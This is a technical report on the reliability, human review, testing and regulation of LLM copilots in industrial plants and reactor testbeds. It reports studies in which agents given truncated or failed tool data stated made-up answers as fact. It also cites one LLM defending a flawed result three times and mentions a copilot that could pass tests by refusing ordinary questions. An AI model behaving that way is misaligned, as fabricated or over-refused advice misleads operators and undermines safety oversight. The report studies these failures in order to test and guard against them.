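*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a copilot for a laboratory rig at Texas A&M University. In the rig, electric heaters replace nuclear fuel, and three connected water loops carry the heat away. The copilot uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which receives live measurements and a digital twin's predictions. It has no tools, so it can only comment on the numbers in its prompt.

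The paper includes one complete exchange. The rig is idle at about 26 °C, and the user wants enough heat for 1.89 kW of electricity. The twin predicts the state the rig would reach at that power. GPT-4o compared the idle readings with this predicted state and treated the differences as signs of a fault. It attributed the cool secondary loop to "inadequate heat transfer", although the heaters were delivering no power and there was no heat to transfer.

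The copilot mainly recommended moving the control rod from fully inserted to about 65.91%, which it claimed would raise the power to about 5.33 kW. In this rig, the rod and the heaters have separate control signals, so an operator who followed the advice literally might move the rod and leave the heaters off.

Lim and colleagues assessed the answer themselves and praised it for recommending 5% increments with 30-second holds and a pause at a rod position of 80%. The printed answer includes neither recommendation and only advises adjusting the rod gradually. They also report that GPT-4o flagged impossible readings, such as negative flow rates, but don't give the number of trials.

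A reviewer with a calculator could have found another problem in the same data. The rig doesn't generate electricity, so the researchers estimate it as 45% of the heat that reaches the third loop. For that loop, the twin predicted a flow of 0.1018 kg/s and a temperature rise from 26.25 to 32.05 °C. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes 4.18 kJ, so

heat = 0.1018 × 4.18 × (32.05 − 26.25) = 2.47 kW

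electricity = 0.45 × 2.47 = 1.11 kW

This is 41% less than the user asked for, which GPT-4o didn't mention. The twin's prediction caused the shortfall. The paper reports that the twin predicted an electrical output of 1,096 W when the true value was 1,889 W.

Lim and colleagues suggest that operator experience can compensate for such errors, but no operators took part in the evaluation. To measure whether operators detect bad advice, the researchers would have to show them both right and wrong recommendations and count how many of each they reject.

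The rig's dashboard helps by showing live readings and the twin's predictions alongside GPT-4o's answer. But only the live readings are independent evidence, because GPT-4o bases its forecast on the same predictions the operator sees.

### Concerns on the factory floor

In the detergent factory study, 11 operators and managers in three focus groups tried a non-LLM assistant with data from a simulated production line. One worry was that it "might not give good recommendations if it's only half full of knowledge". Others doubted that text could describe mechanical problems well enough, or that the system could match two people's descriptions of the same fault. Participants also wanted an engineer to confirm changes to settings.

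Later versions of the assistant used GPT-3.5. After trying one, a manager warned that "if the responses are not adequate, you risk safety". Managers also expected two or three bad experiences to put operators off using the assistant. Ignoring a copilot protects operators from its wrong advice, but it also means they miss its correct warnings.

Another remark in the study suggests how formal approval could fail. The factories use cards for routine maintenance, and an operator said that people often turned them around without doing the task. If operators had to tick a box to confirm that they had checked a copilot's advice, they could easily tick it without checking the advice.

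### One wrong unit and four kinds of review

This hypothetical example uses dimensions from the Texas A&M rig. An operator asks whether the heaters can run at 15 kW with water entering at 55 °C and flowing at 8 litres per minute. The water must stay below 80 °C. The copilot's calculation tool takes the flow rate in US gallons per minute, but the LLM enters 8 without converting it. The copilot answers, "Yes. At that flow, the water will leave at about 62 °C, well below the limit."

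The tool calculates the temperature rise as

ΔT = P / (ṁc)

where P is the heating power, ṁ the flow in kg/s and c the heat capacity of water.

| | What the operator asked | What the tool received |
|---|---|---|
| Heater power | 15 kW | 15 kW |
| Water temperature at the inlet | 55 °C | 55 °C |
| Flow | 8 litres/min (0.133 kg/s) | 8 gallons/min (0.505 kg/s) |
| Temperature rise | 26.9 °C | 7.1 °C |
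| Water temperature at the outlet | 81.9 °C | 62.1 °C |

The answer agrees with the tool's output, and a range check would accept the flow because the rig's pumps can deliver up to 0.76 kg/s. The words "at that flow" hide the mistake. The kind of review determines whether anyone finds it.

| Kind of review | Finds the wrong unit if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the finished answer | 62 °C seems too low to the operator | The answer doesn't show the flow |
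| Reading the tool call beside the answer | The operator compares the units | People may stop reading it |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | The operator's own estimate is close to 82 °C | It takes time and skill |
| A second engineer's calculation | The engineer starts from the original question | It takes longest |

Displaying the tool call takes little effort, but the layout affects whether a reviewer notices an error. "8 gallons/min" directly below "8 litres/min" is hard to miss, whereas "0.505 kg/s" would reveal the error only to someone who did the conversion. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. Comparing two units is easy, so displaying the input should help more than a paragraph of reasoning.

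Halse recommends asking the LLM to list every assumption in its answer. This takes seconds and may reveal a missing condition. In the example, however, the LLM could write that it assumed 8 litres per minute, because it generates the list as text. The logged tool call contains the value and unit the tool actually used.

Having people decide before they see the advice is one of several techniques known as cognitive forcing. According to *Trusting the Tool*, these techniques reduce over-reliance in AI-assisted decisions generally, so they probably do the same for plant operators, though the size of the effect is unknown. A rough expectation that the water will come out near the limit is enough to make 62 °C look suspicious to an operator.

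A second engineer catches the most errors by doing the calculation independently. Suppose each of two engineers misses 20% of errors. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, both miss 4% of errors. If the second engineer only reads the first one's conclusion and agrees, the two still miss 20%. In the example, a second engineer who copied the inputs from the tool call would get 62.1 °C again.

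A person reviewing a whole simulation model needs more than a list of its inputs. *On Integrating Resilience and Human Oversight into LLM-Assisted Modeling Workflows* (Lekshmi P and Karanjkar, 2026) describes FactoryFlow, in which an LLM turns a description of a factory into a simulation. The user sees the LLM's stated assumptions, the code and a block diagram that software derives from the code. Before accepting the model, the user can edit the description, the assumptions or the code. Software with fixed rules then checks for errors such as isolated machines and missing connections. If the LLM has connected two machines in the wrong order, the model may pass these checks, but someone who knows the factory could spot the mistake in the diagram.

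The length of the code also determines whether anyone can review it. In a format that lists every machine and connection separately, a 100-by-100 grid of machines requires 10,000 entries for the machines and about 40,000 for the connections. Lekshmi P and Karanjkar instead have the LLM write Python, where a short loop can describe the same grid. They developed this mainly to reduce the LLM's errors, but a person can also read the loop in a minute, whereas reading 50,000 entries is impractical.

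### Safeguard or shift of responsibility

People know things about a plant that aren't in its software. An operator may have seen a mechanic dismantle the standby pump that morning, or may know that a certain detergent foams and has to run slowly. In Chiang and He's graphene project, a person found the coding errors behind a result that the LLM had defended three times. The pathologists switched to the AI's side of the threshold in only 12% of assessments. Fixed rules can't replace this judgement, because nobody can anticipate every circumstance.

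The opposing argument is that many plans for human review specify who is accountable but not how that person would find a mistake. Halse writes that "Engineers must always own the recommendation". Kernan Freire and colleagues suggest that presenting an assistant as a supporting tool could remind operators that they are still accountable. Accountability gives people a reason to check, but it doesn't give them more time or an independent reading to check against. *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, a review by Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim (2026), concludes that most approaches in the field don't adequately address human oversight or real-time validation. The structure it proposes for combining LLMs with human review is untested.

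Each argument is right about a different situation. An engineer choosing a design has hours to run a separate simulation and can reject the advice with little consequence. The operator of the simulated acetone plant had less than seven minutes after the reflux pump failed. If the screen shows only a finished recommendation, the operator's approval in those minutes mostly determines who gets blamed. A company should therefore count an operator's approval as protection only against the kinds of mistakes its operators have caught in trials with the same screen and time limit. It should leave comparisons with fixed limits to automatic checks.

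## How much testing would show that a copilot is reliable?

Before engineers or operators rely on a copilot's advice, its developers need to know how often that advice is wrong and why. They can't learn why from one overall score. Suppose an LLM passes the right power and speed to AgentAM's tools 98.5% of the time, and the surrogate's defect label matches the simulation 93.4% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 92% of the copilot's labels are right. A perfect LLM would raise that only to 93.4%, while a perfect surrogate would raise it to 98.5%.

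The language layer and the surrogate also need different reference answers. To test them, developers compare the LLM's answers with what the tools return, and the surrogate's predictions with simulations or measurements.

Testers still have to check the whole system, because its components interact. AgentAM's wrong labels are all near a threshold, and requests for the least spatter usually lead to settings near that threshold. Testing the whole system would therefore mean printing with the settings the copilot recommends.

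Rojas and colleagues propose reporting four groups of results separately: how well the system does the task, whether its results agree with a trusted solver, whether it reports them faithfully and fails safely, and how much time and money it takes. Reporting only a good task score could hide failures in the other groups.

### AgentAM's test protocol

Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani wrote 145 prompts in 14 categories and ran each one five times, each time in a new conversation. Sixty-five test whether the LLM passes the right power and speed to the tools. Another 30 are requests for scans or optimised settings. The rest include impossible requests, powers outside the trained range, other alloys, ambiguous questions and follow-up questions.

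The researchers obtained the correct answers by calling the same tools directly, without the LLM, so the surrogate's own errors don't affect the scores.

A program can compare numbers more easily than it can judge whether an answer admits a limitation. The researchers' keyword search missed wrong explanations and failed some correct answers that used unexpected words, so they had two instances of Claude score 260 runs against a written rubric. Neither saw the other's scores, and a run passed only if both passed it.

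Test questions can also contain mistakes. Two of AgentAM's 15 optimisation prompts turned out to have no solution, so the researchers scored them as impossible requests. In a benchmark of simulated tools, Gurram found that the stored list of correct tool calls contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks. In some tasks, the generating software had drawn a new random value for the answer instead of reusing the one in the question. Scoring against the faulty list would have lowered the measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

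AgentAM's prompts are weak in a different way because its developers wrote them. Developers know which inputs their tools accept, so their prompts probably contain fewer typos, pasted tables and workshop terms than real questions. Engineers who have never seen the list of tools would write more realistic prompts.

The two raters belong to the same family of LLMs as the copilot and may share its blind spots, so they could both be wrong on some of the 95.8% of runs where they agreed. Gurram measured agreement between LLM judges and human raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of judge and instructions.

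All of AgentAM's runs also used a single version of Claude. Another LLM, or a later version, would need its own test.

### What 385 runs without an error show

In 385 runs, AgentAM's LLM reported a spatter volume from a tool and never altered it. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that n independent runs contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

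(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 385 runs, the bound is 3/385, or about 0.8%. A workshop that asked for 200 spatter values a day could therefore still get an average of up to 1.6 altered values a day, despite the test result.

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval fails here. With an observed error rate p̂, it gives

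p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

which is exactly zero, with no uncertainty at all, when there are no errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals of this type for small test sets and for sets of related questions.

### Repeats of the same prompt

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but AgentAM's 385 runs may come from as few as 77 prompts with five repeats each. An LLM that handles a prompt correctly once will probably do so again, so the repeats add less information than new prompts would.

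Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measure this with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between prompts, as opposed to differences between repeats of the same prompt. With n prompts and T repeats of each, their formula for the variance of the average score implies that the runs are worth about

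nT / (1 + (T − 1) × ICC)

independent runs.

AgentAM's published list of failed answers suggests an ICC of about 0.5. The raters failed 34 of 260 runs, all from just 15 of the 52 prompts, and three prompts failed in all five runs. The table shows a range because altered numbers might cluster differently and the formula is only approximate when there are no failures.

| ICC | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper bound | Altered values a day, at 200 questions |
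|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (repeats are independent) | 385 | 0.8% | up to 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 2.3% | up to 4.7 |
| 1 (repeats always agree) | 77 | 3.9% | up to 7.8 |

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend testing as many different prompts as possible when the number of runs is fixed. With an ICC of 0.5, running 725 different prompts once each, instead of 145 prompts five times each, would have reduced the standard error of AgentAM's average scores by about 42%. A few repeats are still useful because they show whether the copilot gives two engineers different answers to the same question.

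Reworded versions of the same prompt are not independent tests. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether LLM agents break EU law, has 600 requests made from 60 originals, and it uses wider confidence intervals to allow for this.

Showing that a copilot's error rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent runs without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. AgentAM took a median of 9.5 seconds per question, so it could finish 30,000 in a little over three days. Finding 30,000 independent questions would be harder. A program could generate that many pairs of power and speed, but if it put them all into the same sentence, the test would give very little evidence about other wordings.

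Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the targets in safety standards. Developers can avoid most of this testing for altered numbers by having fixed code print the values, because they can test that code like any other software.

### Counting serious errors separately

Suppose copilot A recommends a slightly wrong speed in 20 of 1,000 answers, and copilot B labels a setting that causes lack of fusion as Good in 5 of 1,000. B is more accurate, at 99.5% compared with 98%, but its errors lead to parts whose layers don't bond.

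*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for low, medium or high severity. Its harm score is 1 minus the average weight of the tasks with violations. If A's errors count as low severity and B's as high, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0. The score doesn't measure how often violations occur, so the paper separately reports the share of tasks without violations.

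Adding up the weights would not distinguish A from B. A severe error counts only four times as much as a minor one, so A's 20 minor errors and B's five severe errors both total 5. But a failed aerospace part can cost thousands of times more than a slightly slow print. Manufacturers should therefore either set weights from their own costs or, more simply, count the most serious errors separately and set a strict limit for them.

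The test should also include extra questions on which a mistake would be serious, such as those about settings near a defect threshold. The overall failure rate in the test will then differ from the rate in use, so developers have to calculate the rate in use by weighting the failure rate for each type of question by how often users ask it. If 5% of answers about settings near a threshold are wrong, 0.1% of other answers are wrong, and one in ten of users' questions is about settings near a threshold, then about 0.6% of answers in use will be wrong.

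### Breaking the tools on purpose

AgentAM's tools worked normally in the main test. Fault injection means deliberately breaking a tool or changing its output, then recording how the system responds.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six LLMs on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, by injecting faults into the results their tools returned. The LLMs treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but plausible wrong values, such as a number off by 20% to 60%, in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the tools sometimes produced real errors. Adding an instruction to check each result made no difference.

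LLM agents can make more mistakes with incomplete data than with no data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports 2,100 runs of four agents with faulty files, databases and web services. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 15.3% of runs where they were denied permission to read a file, and in 38.3% of runs where they received data that were cut short but looked normal. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A plant database that returned only the first six hours of a 12-hour temperature record could cause the same kind of mistake.

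Gurram changed an input instead of an output, for example by replacing the city in the first tool call. The error rate rose from 52.4% in normal runs to 74.5% in altered runs of the same tasks. Three LLM judges scoring the same runs by majority vote found a rise of only 2.5 percentage points, because they had no correct values to compare the answers with. Gemini-2.0-Flash appeared unaffected only because it had run no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs.

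A fault-injection test has to confirm that the fault took effect. In 84 of the 307 runs in which Kaynar and colleagues triggered the incomplete-data fault, it changed nothing, for instance because the tool had returned only one row. The test also needs fault-free runs for comparison, because results can vary without a fault. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

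It also matters whether the copilot could have detected the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the true value in time, too late or never. If AgentAM's server returned a depth of 143 µm instead of 133 µm, with all other values changed to match, the LLM could not detect the error. Engineers have to find such errors by testing the surrogate. But if the server returned 133 µm with the label Good, the label would contradict AgentAM's own threshold of 137 µm, and a simple rule could block the answer.

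### A test plan

The table uses AgentAM for its examples, except for sensor data, which AgentAM doesn't use.

| Test | Example | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | "300 W at 0.6 m/s" and "600 mm/s, three hundred watts" | Both produce the same tool call |
| Missing data | "Will 300 W work?" | The copilot asks for the speed or states its assumption |
| Out-of-range request | A prediction at 500 W | The answer gives the trained range and the value used, or declines |
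| Infeasible request | A defect-free setting at 800 mm/s or faster | The answer states that none exists |
| Disconnected tool | The server stops during a conversation | No predicted values or verdicts appear |
| Stale sensor data | A temperature reading stays frozen for an hour | The software rejects the reading, or the answer gives its age |
| Wrong back-end result | A 133 µm deep melt pool with the label Good | The software blocks or flags the answer |
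| Excessive refusals | Ordinary questions within the trained range | The copilot answers them |

The last test catches a copilot that passes the others by refusing to answer. *AgentCheck* (2026) lists other faults worth adding, including two tools that return conflicting values, a tool that answers a different question, and an empty result with no error message. In each case, the agent passes only if it flags the problem.

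The more tool calls a task makes, the more likely it is to hit a fault. If each call has a 10% chance of an injected fault, a task with five calls has a 41% chance of at least one. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) therefore gives every system it compares the same schedule of faults, so that none gets an easier test by chance.

A plant could start with 300 different prompts for each of the eight tests. If a test produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for that type of question would be about 1%, provided the prompts were independent. All 2,400 runs would take just over six hours at AgentAM's typical speed. These runs would be enough to find common faults before a trial with engineers, but they would not show that a dangerous error is rare.

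### What to repeat after a change

A new LLM version or a reworded standing instruction can affect any answer, so developers should repeat all the language tests. The surrogate's accuracy tests remain valid.

After adding the trained range to the tools' output, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani repeated only the out-of-range category. None of the 50 runs gave a wrong range, but they came from just ten prompts, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong ranges is between 6% and 26%, depending on how similar the runs of each prompt were. The repeat also couldn't show whether the longer output had affected answers in other categories.

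After refitting the surrogate, engineers need to compare it with simulations again, especially near thresholds and at the settings the optimiser recommends. A program can update the correct answers for the language tests by calling the new tools. Someone should also check the prompts, because a request that used to have a solution may no longer have one.

If the plant changes, for example when a pump is replaced, the surrogate needs fresh measurements. The language tests can wait unless equipment names, units or permitted ranges have also changed.

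Comparing two versions works best with the same prompts. Suppose 12 prompts fail only with the new LLM and four fail only with the old one. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for such pairs:

χ² = (|12 − 4| − 1)² / (12 + 4) = 3.1

The usual threshold is 3.84, so the difference could be due to chance. But if one of the 12 new failures is a dangerous setting labelled Good, engineers should find the cause whatever the test result.

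### What to log in use

The records that help trace a bad setting to its source also help with testing. They should also include the versions of the standing instruction, tools and surrogate, along with the time of each sensor reading, any clamped input or blocked answer, the operator's decision and what the plant did next.

The log must distinguish the tool call that the LLM wrote from the one that the software ran. Of the 33,583 runs that Gurram rescored, 12,673 had only the final answer and the number of steps, so nobody could check which tools had run. Checking only the answer is more lenient. On 1,040 runs with complete logs, it accepted 49.4%, while the full check accepted 41.5%.

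Logged questions can also replace some of the developers' prompts. A program can compare the numbers in every answer with the tool outputs, and an engineer can check a random sample of complete answers. If the engineer checked 30 answers a week and found no errors in ten weeks, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1%, assuming the questions were independent. The sample has to be random rather than drawn from complaints, because complaints include only the mistakes that someone noticed.

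## What do safety standards and regulators require?

Whether one wrong answer in 10,000 is acceptable depends on what safeguards could prevent that answer from causing an accident. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical, electronic and software-based safety systems, gives engineers a way to calculate this. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, names IEC 61508 as the general benchmark of good practice in its *Functional safety* guidance. Some industries have their own versions, including IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 61513 for nuclear power stations.

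These standards separate ordinary control from safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety systems, repeats IEC 61508's definition of a safety function as one intended to achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. In the simulated acetone plant, the controller that holds the reactor at 3.0 bar performs ordinary control, and the interlock that opens the vents at 4.0 bar performs a safety function.

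### How much protection a plant may claim

Engineers assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that rarely has to act, the level limits the probability that it fails when needed. The risk reduction factor is the inverse of that probability, so a function that fails once in 200 demands reduces the risk 200-fold and meets SIL 2.

The table combines the limits in the first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) with HSE's figures for operators, which come from technical guidance written when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts.

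| Protection | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control system | More than 1 in 10 | Below 10 |
| Operator's response, typical | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Operator's response, best case | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

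The best case for operators requires exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training, and someone has to keep monitoring all three.

The 2003 edition is out of date. IEC (2026) sells the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, as the current Part 1. The safety consultancy Kenexis says in its *Functional Safety Podcast* that the ceiling for an ordinary control system is still 10. The current text also limits how many times engineers can count the control system in any one accident scenario.

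The limit is low partly because the control system may itself cause the upset. HSE therefore advises engineers to treat a control system failure as one of the ways an accident can start. The 2003 edition also forbids them to assume that an ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years).

The most optimistic failure rate that engineers may assume for the control system gives a rough yardstick for a copilot. Suppose the copilot recommends 20 settings a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. It would then make a dangerous recommendation every 500 days on average, which is about eight times as often as the assumed rate for the control system. One in 10,000 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, although operators would reject some of the dangerous recommendations.

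### When advice stops being advisory

The plant's hazard study determines how the standards apply to a copilot, even one described as advisory, because the study lists what could go wrong and which protections the plant relies on. IEC 61511 requires the study to describe any risk reduction it attributes to human intervention.

Under HSE's guidance, if a safety function needs an operator to act, the operator is part of the safety-related system, and the supporting software needs the same integrity as the function. A copilot that tells the operator how to respond to a high-pressure alarm therefore becomes part of the protection if the hazard study counts on that response, while one that suggests settings to save energy remains part of ordinary control.

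HSE cites industry guidance under which every safety-related alarm needs a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". An LLM would struggle to meet this requirement because its answers vary. A chat program could display the approved procedure word for word, but then the LLM would add little beyond finding the page.

Neither the 2003 text of IEC 61511 nor HSE's guidance gives an acceptance rate, such as 95%, above which advice counts as control. Routine acceptance still matters because it changes how often the protective system has to act:

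accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the designers of a plant expected one demand every ten years and installed a protective function that fails once in 200 demands. The accident rate is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or one in 2,000 years. The plant then adds a copilot that recommends 20 settings a day. If one in 1,000 of those recommendations would push the plant to a trip limit, the copilot makes 7.3 harmful recommendations a year.

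If operators reject nine out of ten of these, the plant gets 0.73 extra demands a year, and the accident rate rises to 0.83 × 0.005 = 0.00415 a year, or one accident in about 240 years. If operators accept everything, there are more than seven demands a year. HSE treats a function as low-demand only if it has to act no more than once a year. Above that, engineers have to show the function's hourly failure rate, so the original safety calculation no longer applies.

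For safety purposes, advice that operators nearly always follow counts as control, even if someone clicks a button to accept it each time. A plant should list wrong advice as a possible cause of accidents in its hazard study and recalculate if the acceptance rate in its logs rises. The calculation leaves out the demands that operators would have caused on their own. If a copilot prevents more bad settings than it suggests, the total number of demands falls, but a plant would need records from before and after the copilot was introduced to claim this.

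The numerical requirement for using a copilot in a SIL 1 function isn't demanding by itself. By the rule of three, 30 independent and representative demands without a failure would put the upper bound on the probability of failure at 1 in 10. But the 2003 edition notes that engineers can judge many systematic causes of failure, such as design mistakes, only qualitatively. For conventional software, they do this by following prescribed development methods.

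No such methods exist for LLMs. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, describes a gap between how developers build AI and the techniques in conventional safety standards. It concludes that developers need other safety arguments to fill the gap, and that the field has not yet agreed on norms for good practice.

### AI in the next edition of IEC 61508

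The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition of Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026, according to its project record (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The new edition of IEC 61508 will address AI directly, though briefly. *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft scope for Part 1 from the British standards body BSI, divides software into technology classes that build on the ISO/IEC report, which classifies AI by how far it can comply with existing safety standards. Class I software falls under IEC 61508 alone, and class II also has to meet a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The Part 1 scope mentions class III only in connection with the hardware that runs it, but BSI's draft scope for Part 3, on software, includes class III too. The final text may resolve this difference.

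None of these scopes specifies where an LLM belongs. According to the ISO/IEC report, compliance is hard to demonstrate when a model is neither transparent nor complete, so an LLM seems unlikely to fall in class I.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 isn't finished. The *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, describes a first part with requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing or verifying safety functions. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026. A company that wants to certify an LLM in a safety function therefore has no settled way to do so. Conventional protection around a copilot is much easier to justify because the protection can meet existing standards.

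IEC 61513, now in its third edition (IEC, 2026), covers instrumentation and control in new nuclear power stations and in upgrades of existing ones. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US issued a joint paper on AI in September 2024. It sets out considerations for developers but creates no new requirements.

### What CISA and its partners advise

The most direct official statement about LLMs in plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In all, nine agencies from seven countries signed it. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI can be unreliable and invent plausible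 data.

Safety standards and regulators don't define what counts as a safety decision. Opening a relief valve clearly is one, but raising a temperature target by 2 °C usually isn't unless the plant is already near a limit, which the operator may not know.

The guidance accepts AI that only makes recommendations, and suggests that plants put those recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. It is stricter about AI that acts on equipment, which CISA wants to include points where a person can intervene. To counter over-reliance and loss of skill, the guidance recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses.

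Several recommendations would help with problems that copilots have shown in tests:

- Record the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own, so that the log distinguishes its actions from a person's.
- Set performance limits below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Require vendors to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice.
- Send data out of the plant network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in.

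All of these measures are voluntary, and the document reports no tests of how well they work. The agencies admit that current AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that nobody knows whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants.

### When the EU AI Act applies

Unlike CISA's guidance, the EU AI Act is law, and it places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. One high-risk category covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A grid operator's copilot could therefore fall into this category, but the acetone plant's could not, however dangerous the plant, because chemical production isn't on the list.

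Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a copilot is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The second condition could cover a copilot whose bad advice overloads a power line. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or the people around it, such as systems that monitor water pressure. On that reading, a copilot that only looks for cheaper settings would not be a safety component.

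Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on this classification. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare material for a human assessment. A developer who relies on the exemption has to document why it applies. An "advisory only" label on the screen wouldn't be enough if the manual told operators to follow the recommendations in an emergency.

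A company that uses an assistant can also take on the developer's duties without meaning to. If it buys an assistant for searching manuals and then uses it to guide emergency switching on a power grid, it has changed the system's purpose and may count as the provider of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act.

FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment among the duties for such systems. Three other duties are most directly relevant to wrong advice.

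| Duty | What the Act requires | A reasonable way to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A level appropriate to the purpose, with the figures in the instructions for use | Publish separate error rates for the LLM and the surrogate |
| Logging | Automatic records, which the user keeps for at least six months | Store each question, tool call, result and answer |
| Human oversight | Competent people who know the system's limits and can reject its output or stop it | Test whether operators reject wrong advice in realistic conditions |

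The Act sets no numerical accuracy target, so a 2% error rate could be acceptable for one copilot and far too high for another. Six months of logs may also be too little, because a pipe overloaded by a bad setting can take years to crack.

These duties don't apply yet because an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, they will apply to stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* adds that the amendment clarifies parts of the Act's scope, so companies should classify a copilot under the amended text.

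Systems on the market before the deadline generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Copilots may not stay exempt for long, because developers often replace the underlying LLM. Whether a new LLM counts as a significant change will probably depend on how much it changes the copilot's behaviour.

### Simulation codes and the engineer's signature

The safety standards don't explain how to judge a physics simulation. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes separate codes for this, including V&V 10 for solid mechanics and V&V 20 for fluid flow and heat transfer. V&V 20 compares a simulated value S with a measured value D:

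E = S − D

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

E is the difference between the simulated and measured values, and u is the combined uncertainty from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement. The model's own error probably lies between E − u and E + u.

Suppose a simulation gives a melt pool depth of 155 µm and a test track measures 149 µm, so E is 6 µm. If the three uncertainties are 2, 4 and 3 µm, then u is 5.4 µm, and the simulation probably overstates the depth by 0.6 to 11.4 µm. Even if it overstates the depth by 11.4 µm, the pool is still 6.6 µm deeper than a 137 µm powder layer.

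Under the code, the engineer decides how much error is acceptable. ASME's V&V 40, a standard for medical devices, helps set that limit by calling for more evidence when a model has more influence on a decision and when a mistake would do more harm. The same principle makes sense for surrogates.

CISA states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. In the United States, licensed engineers are responsible for the documents they seal, and the ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign plans that are outside their competence or weren't prepared under their direction and control. An engineer who signs a copilot's design without checking it would break that rule. Many states don't require a licence for engineering inside a manufacturing company, so the employer is often responsible for designs made there. Depending on the contract,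 a company may be able to recover money from the copilot's vendor, but the engineer would still be responsible for the design.

### A design assistant and a control-room assistant

Suppose a design assistant uses a surrogate to recommend the pressure at which a reactor's vents should open. An engineer recalculates the value in a validated simulation, starting from the original plant data, and signs the result. The assistant has no role once the plant is running, so it needs no safety integrity level (SIL) of its own and doesn't count as part of operating infrastructure under the EU AI Act.

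However, the vent itself is a safety function. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires an assessment of the tools that engineers use to develop a safety system, in proportion to their effect on safety. Its examples include simulation and modelling tools, and the assessment should cover their operating history and known defects. Here the final value comes from the engineer's simulation, so that tool needs the strongest evidence. If the engineer only reran the assistant's surrogate with the assistant's inputs, the assistant and its surrogate would need that evidence too.

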